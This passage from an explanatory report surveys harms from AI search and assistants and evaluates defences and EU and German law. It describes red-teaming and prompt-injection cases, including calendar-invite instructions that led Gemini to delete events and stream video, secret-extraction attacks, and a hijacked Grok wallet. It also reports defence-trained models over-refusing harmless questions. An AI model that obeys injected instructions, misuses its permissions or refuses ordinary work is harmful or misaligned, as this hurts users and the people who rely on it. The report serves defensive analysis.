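Even so, ordinary errors could do more harm in total. At Xu's share and a 9% error rate, Google would give about 62 billion wrong answers a year. If each cost people a tenth of a cent on average, the total would be $62 million. The computer scientist David Bader told The Deep View that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. He may be right, but the total depends on the average cost of an error, which nobody has measured.

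The harm could be much greater for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got AI overviews for 96.4% of them. An AI model graded the overviews using a marking scheme that physicians had written for each question. Some schemes listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions included it.

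The questions came from an OpenAI benchmark and averaged 44 words, so they were much more detailed than most searches. That probably explains why overviews appeared more often than they did for the health queries in Xu's sample (26.6%). The marking may also have been harsh, because the physicians wrote the marking schemes for chatbot conversations. But the questions were closer to those worried people ask than SimpleQA's trivia is, and no attacker was involved. Google also gave readers no sources to check in 17.6% of its answers to the highest-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for the lowest-risk ones.

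### What made the harm larger

The permissions of Meta's assistant mattered most, because the attackers' requests would have achieved nothing if it had only been able to explain how to reset a password. Attackers typed the requests themselves, and no reader had to believe a false answer, so *r* and *a* drop out of the formula. *N* depended on how often attackers tried. They breached about 20,000 of the roughly 34,000 accounts they attacked, or 59%. Meta's size mattered mainly because it gave them so many accounts to choose from.

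The theft from Grok's wallet also depended on an automated action. The money would have moved even if no person had read Grok's reply.

The image edits are the clearest case of reach increasing harm, because ordinary users of a large network made the requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* estimated an average of 190 such images a minute over 11 days. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier undressing tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

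Of these, easy access probably had the most effect on the number of images. The number fell sharply when X limited the feature to paying users, although X still had the same audience. Public replies had more effect on the harm from each image, because they showed it to the victim's friends and followers.

Both of Grok's 2025 failures spread widely mainly because Grok is a shared system. A single edit in May and a single code update in July each changed its replies across X.

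The scammers who hid links in adverts depended most on paid promotion. Without click counts, there is no way to tell how much Grok's name added to the harm.

Borrowed authority seems more important for the scam phone numbers. A person looking for a cruise line's helpline has little reason to call a number on an unknown website, but may trust the same number in Google's answer. Each caller could also lose a lot of money, so the scam could be profitable even if very few people called.

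In the case of the alleged NFL impostor, the loss per person mattered far more than reach. The alleged $1.3 million loss averages about $50,000 for each of the 26 victims investigators have identified. Only the women he was trying to persuade had much reason to search for his name.

### What kept the harm smaller

The hot-dog article fooled products with enormous audiences, but it did little harm, mainly because hardly anyone asked the question.

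The "Summarize with AI" buttons have a similar limit, since their effect depends mainly on how many people click them.

Central control can also reduce harm, because a company that runs one assistant for all its users can fix it for all of them, as xAI did within hours of the May 2025 edit. In July, xAI's delay in switching Grok off contributed more to the harm than anything except the faulty update.

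A central fix works less well when the false information is on other people's websites. Google can remove one scam number from its answers, but the scammer can publish another, which is probably why the problem lasted for months after Google knew about it.

Companies also have to notice a problem before they can fix it. Many people saw Grok's public replies, and reporters and users identified both of its 2025 failures within a day. The Instagram attacks happened in private chats and went on for 44 days. If Meta's upper bound is close to the true total, attackers stole an average of about 460 accounts a day. Thefts may have increased near the end, when instructions spread on Telegram, but Meta has not published daily figures.

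Public posting helped outsiders to measure the harm from Grok's sexualised images before it helped to stop that harm, because observers can't make a company act. Everyone could see the images by the first days of January, but X didn't announce a block on such edits until January 14.

Models' resistance to hidden instructions also limits the harm, but how much depends on the attacker. If a system received 60,000 relevant queries and always retrieved the attacker's page, the success rate against closed-source models in Khodayari's study (5 in 800) would mean about 375 altered answers, while the rate for the email attack by Chang's team (about 80%) would mean 48,000. The comparison is only illustrative, since the two teams tested different systems and tasks.

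For the Pravda network, competition from reliable sources probably matters most, because it largely confines the network's influence to obscure claims that few people ask about. But an obscure topic can become popular overnight. If a village on the front line is in the news, for example, many people may search for it before reliable reports appear.

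## Defences and legal duties, and how well they work

A defence can lower any factor in the formula for expected harm. Better ranking makes the system less likely to retrieve an attacker's page (*r*), and better training makes the model less likely to be swayed by it (*c*). A confirmation step gives the user a chance not to act (*a*), and tighter permissions reduce the loss if the other defences fail (*L*). The best-measured defences lower *c* for hidden instructions, but most of the real incidents had other causes.

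### Ranking and spam filters

AI search first selects which pages to give the model. If a spam filter removes a scammer's page, or the ranking program places it too low, the model never receives the fake phone number on it. Filtering and ranking work against both planted claims and hidden instructions, because the system can assess a page by its source as well as its wording. Even a poor filter can help. Dong and colleagues tested one that missed more than half of the unreliable pages but still cut the attack success rate by about half.

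Ranking is weakest in a data void, where the system has nothing better to put above the false page. The system could instead decline to answer or tell the user that it found only one source. But NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots have become less likely to decline.

Ranking also cannot help when the user chooses what the assistant reads, by tagging Grok under a post or asking for a summary of an open page.

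### Marking outside text as untrusted

The system can put markers around each retrieved page and tell the model to treat everything between them as information, not instructions. Microsoft made prompt injection harder this way in research cited by *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

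The markers give only partial protection because they are only text, and the model may not follow them. They don't protect against false claims, because the model is supposed to use the information in the pages. They also don't cover "Summarize with AI" buttons, which deliver a company's words as the user's own message.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can also train a model on examples of injected instructions paired with correct responses. This seems to help, since the models in Dong's study resisted injections better than misinformation, but a model can also learn the wrong thing from such training.

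*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. In typical training data, the attack comes late in the input and uses certain words. The researchers suspected that models learn to reject anything with those features, harmful or not.

Researchers put two ordinary exam questions in one prompt and examined each answer separately. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge.

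| Model | First question refused | First question correct | Second question refused | Second question correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the extra training | 0.5% | 68% | 4% | 62% |
| With StruQ | 6% | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| With SecAlign | 3.5% | 55% | 34% | 29.5% |

The StruQ model could still answer most questions when they came first, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer them. SecAlign did less damage to Llama 3, but it made Mistral refuse almost 90% of the second questions. Li and colleagues also found that adding a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

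The figures show that a high rejection rate for attacks is not enough to judge a defence, because a model that refuses nearly everything would also have one. They come from research methods applied to old models, so they do not show how ChatGPT or Gemini handles a second question.

### Filtering what the model reads

The simplest input filter blocks phrases seen in earlier attacks. David C warns against relying on it, because people can reword an instruction in countless ways. The filter would still stop most of the crude instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

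A more flexible filter uses another language model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to read the user's request alongside the outside text, delete any instructions that don't belong and pass on the rest. It needs to see the request because many instructions are harmless. An email setting out someone's tasks for the week, for example, is full of commands that the user may want listed.

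Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced the assistants' usefulness by about 1%. PromptArmor, another filter, cut the success rate to 5.9% and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. With "sandwich" prompting, which repeats the user's instruction after the outside text, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time.

For each benchmark, the researchers made the test stricter by counting only the most successful of several attack methods. But they left out attacks that search automatically for the most effective wording, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence. Even if only 2.2% of attacks succeeded, an attacker's email that reached 1,000 assistants would get about 22 of them to follow its instructions.

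DataFilter looks for instructions, so it would leave a fake helpline number untouched.

### Filtering what the assistant sends out

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested one by putting three secret codes in a system prompt and having an AI attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, then used the most successful to write the next ten. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

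| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---:|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's messages as data | 84 |
| Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

Most of these defences looked fairly good in a short test of 25 rounds. An evaluation that stops early or uses a fixed list of attacks can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

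The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in repeated tests. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would make 30,000. The lack of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted a leak only if the answer contained the exact text, which the filter was built to block.

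Deep and colleagues concluded that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but this is true only of the five they tested separately. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret was worth 0.3, so the combination kept all three secrets for 500 rounds. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends that company's product for checking defences, which is a reason to read its advice with some care.

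The operator can list the secrets that the filter should block, but nobody has a list of every false claim or fake phone number. The test also covered only messages typed by attackers, not instructions hidden in web pages.

### Checking links

A system can also remove suspicious links from its answers. This would have helped against ChatGPhish and the links that scammers got Grok to post, but not against a scammer's phone number or a false statement that cites a respectable site.

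The check also needs to be accurate. The AI checker that Luo and colleagues tried removed most of the malicious links but also flagged hundreds of harmless addresses.

### Fixed checks and fewer permissions

David C wants developers to focus more on safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Malwarebytes called Meta's support assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that the surrounding system must limit the damage. The address check that Meta promised to fix is one such limit.

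David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could still summarise it but could not open private files. Under this rule, a stranger's Morse code message could not have made Bankrbot move money from Grok's wallet.

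The rule has a drawback, because people often want outside text to affect what an assistant does. The DataFilter paper notes that system-level defences can be secure by design but currently suit only a limited range of tasks, and developers may have to rebuild their products around them. These defences also don't stop an assistant that only answers questions from repeating a false claim, since it needs no special permissions to do so.

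### Asking the user to confirm

Google relies partly on asking users to confirm sensitive actions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes tests in which the researchers put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then used Gemini assistants on their own accounts. Across 14 scenarios, the assistants followed the instructions and, for example, deleted calendar events, opened the windows of a flat and streamed video of the user. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

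Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical before any new defences. They rated all of them as very low to medium after estimating how hard the attacks would be against a set of defences they proposed themselves, such as keeping each agent's data separate and limiting how many actions one request can set off. They did not repeat their attacks, so the lower ratings do not measure how well Google's fixes work.

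The lower ratings also depend on a close call. To estimate how likely an attack was, the researchers scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average. With the defences in place, the scores were 1 for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 0 for inside knowledge, 0 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17.

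An average score below 1.2 counted as "unlikely". If the attack needed a little less expertise and its expertise score rose from 1 to 2, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six threats the researchers rated as medium would then be high under their rules.

Asking users to confirm an action works only if they can recognise a bad request. In the BrowserOS case, a misleading summary led the user to approve an authorisation step. Nassi and colleagues left a similar safeguard, a countdown before each action, out of their estimate because it relies on the user to stop the attack. Confirmation also gives no protection when the user is the attacker, as in the Instagram account takeovers, where the attackers would have confirmed every step.

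### Reviewing, testing and stopping changes

The defences described so far rely on the operator's instructions being sound, so they would not have prevented Grok's replies about South Africa. To prevent such replies, a company needs software that blocks a prompt change until a second person approves it. xAI said someone got around its review in May 2025, which suggests that the review was not enforced in this way. The review also has to cover code changes, as the July failure showed.

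In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users and checks the results before expanding it. If xAI had applied the July update to one reply in a hundred, the update would have affected about 1% as many replies in the same 16 hours. But the company also has to watch for problems during the release. Meta introduced help for locked-out users gradually, and the break-ins still went on for 44 days.

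David C recommends recording an assistant's inputs, outputs and actions, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal the attack. Meta may have had warning of this kind, since attackers also targeted about 14,000 accounts that they did not breach.

A quick shutdown limits how long an attack lasts, but it can't remove screenshots people have already shared or recover money they have sent.

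### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The NCSC article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model cannot separate the two. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be.

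SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to bring safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to more products, and advises against using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Google sounded more confident in its June 2025 response to Nassi and colleagues, in which it described "multiple layered defenses" and said it had validated them through extensive internal testing. The paper's summary of that response includes no attack success rate from before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Gemini became. Meta's launch post for Muse included no rate either.

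Google says it has made attacks harder. David C agrees that developers can do this but expects some attacks to keep working. The evidence supports both positions, since DataFilter stopped most of the attacks in its tests, but no defence has been shown to stop every determined attacker. The practical disagreement is over how much an assistant should be allowed to do while some attacks still work, and companies are giving their assistants more permissions.

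Even a complete fix for prompt injection would not solve the problem of planted content, because a model that perfectly separated instructions from information would still have treated Germain's hot-dog article as information.

### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

Companies mostly choose their own defences, but some large ones have legal duties to reduce risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections and public security. They must also have a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

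X and Google Search already had these duties when they added Grok and AI Overviews. ChatGPT was harder to classify because it is a chatbot that sometimes searches the web. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with this status (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

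The extra duties do not apply to ChatGPT until January 2027, and it is not yet clear how much of the product they cover. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, because the law also covers systems related to the search engine. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

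*When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, argues that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its owner calls it. Other assistants that search the web could therefore also qualify if they have enough users in the EU.

Regulators have begun to ask whether Google is meeting its duties. In April 2026, Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, asked the European Commission to examine Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to FNSI's *Editoria, Agcom invia una segnalazione alla Commissione Ue sui servizi IA*. Newspaper publishers had complained that the summaries made their articles less visible and could contain errors or invented information that readers could not easily check. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case in response.

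The DSA requires companies to manage risks, but it largely leaves the choice of defence to them and depends on their recognising the risks first. X's annual risk reports did not mention Grok as a risk. Researchers' right to access company data may prove more useful, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people saw most of the planted answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to study manipulated answers.

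### Who is liable for a false AI answer

The DSA also protects companies that only store other people's content, so a company's liability can depend on whether an AI answer counts as the company's own statement. Two German courts considered this question within a week of each other.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google in a case brought by two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). In January, Google's search box had suggested searching for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". People who did so got an AI Overview that began with "yes", followed by accusations that the business used subscription traps and often changed its name. The AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies.

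The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form. They filled it in, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. The court disagreed because the overview evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the article cited first did not mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and denied Google the protection that the DSA gives to hosts.

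Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was understandable on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The evidence that people rarely open sources supports the court on this point.

The court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the court rejected some of the publishers' claims and that Google said it would appeal. The ruling may therefore not last.

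On June 1, the Berlin Regional Court II took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case about perfumes that imitate well-known brands. It found that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The unfair competition claims also failed because the parties were not competitors, as kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* explains. The two courts disagree about how ordinary users see an AI summary, but their rulings do not directly contradict each other because they apply different laws to different complaints.

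Grünecker, a law firm, suggests that the Munich court's approach to complaints may matter more to search companies than its view of authorship. Once someone complains, the court expects Google to compare the overview with its sources, even if the mistake is not obvious. The court did not decide whether Google has to do this before anyone complains.

This check would catch many of the AI's own mistakes but little planted content. When a scammer publishes a fake helpline number and an AI Overview repeats it, the overview matches its source. The Munich court's strongest reason for holding Google responsible would also not apply, because the false claim would be on the linked page. A victim could try to sue the scammer, if the scammer could be found. Neither German case involved a user who had lost money by relying on an AI answer, so neither settles whether such a user could recover the money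 from the search company.
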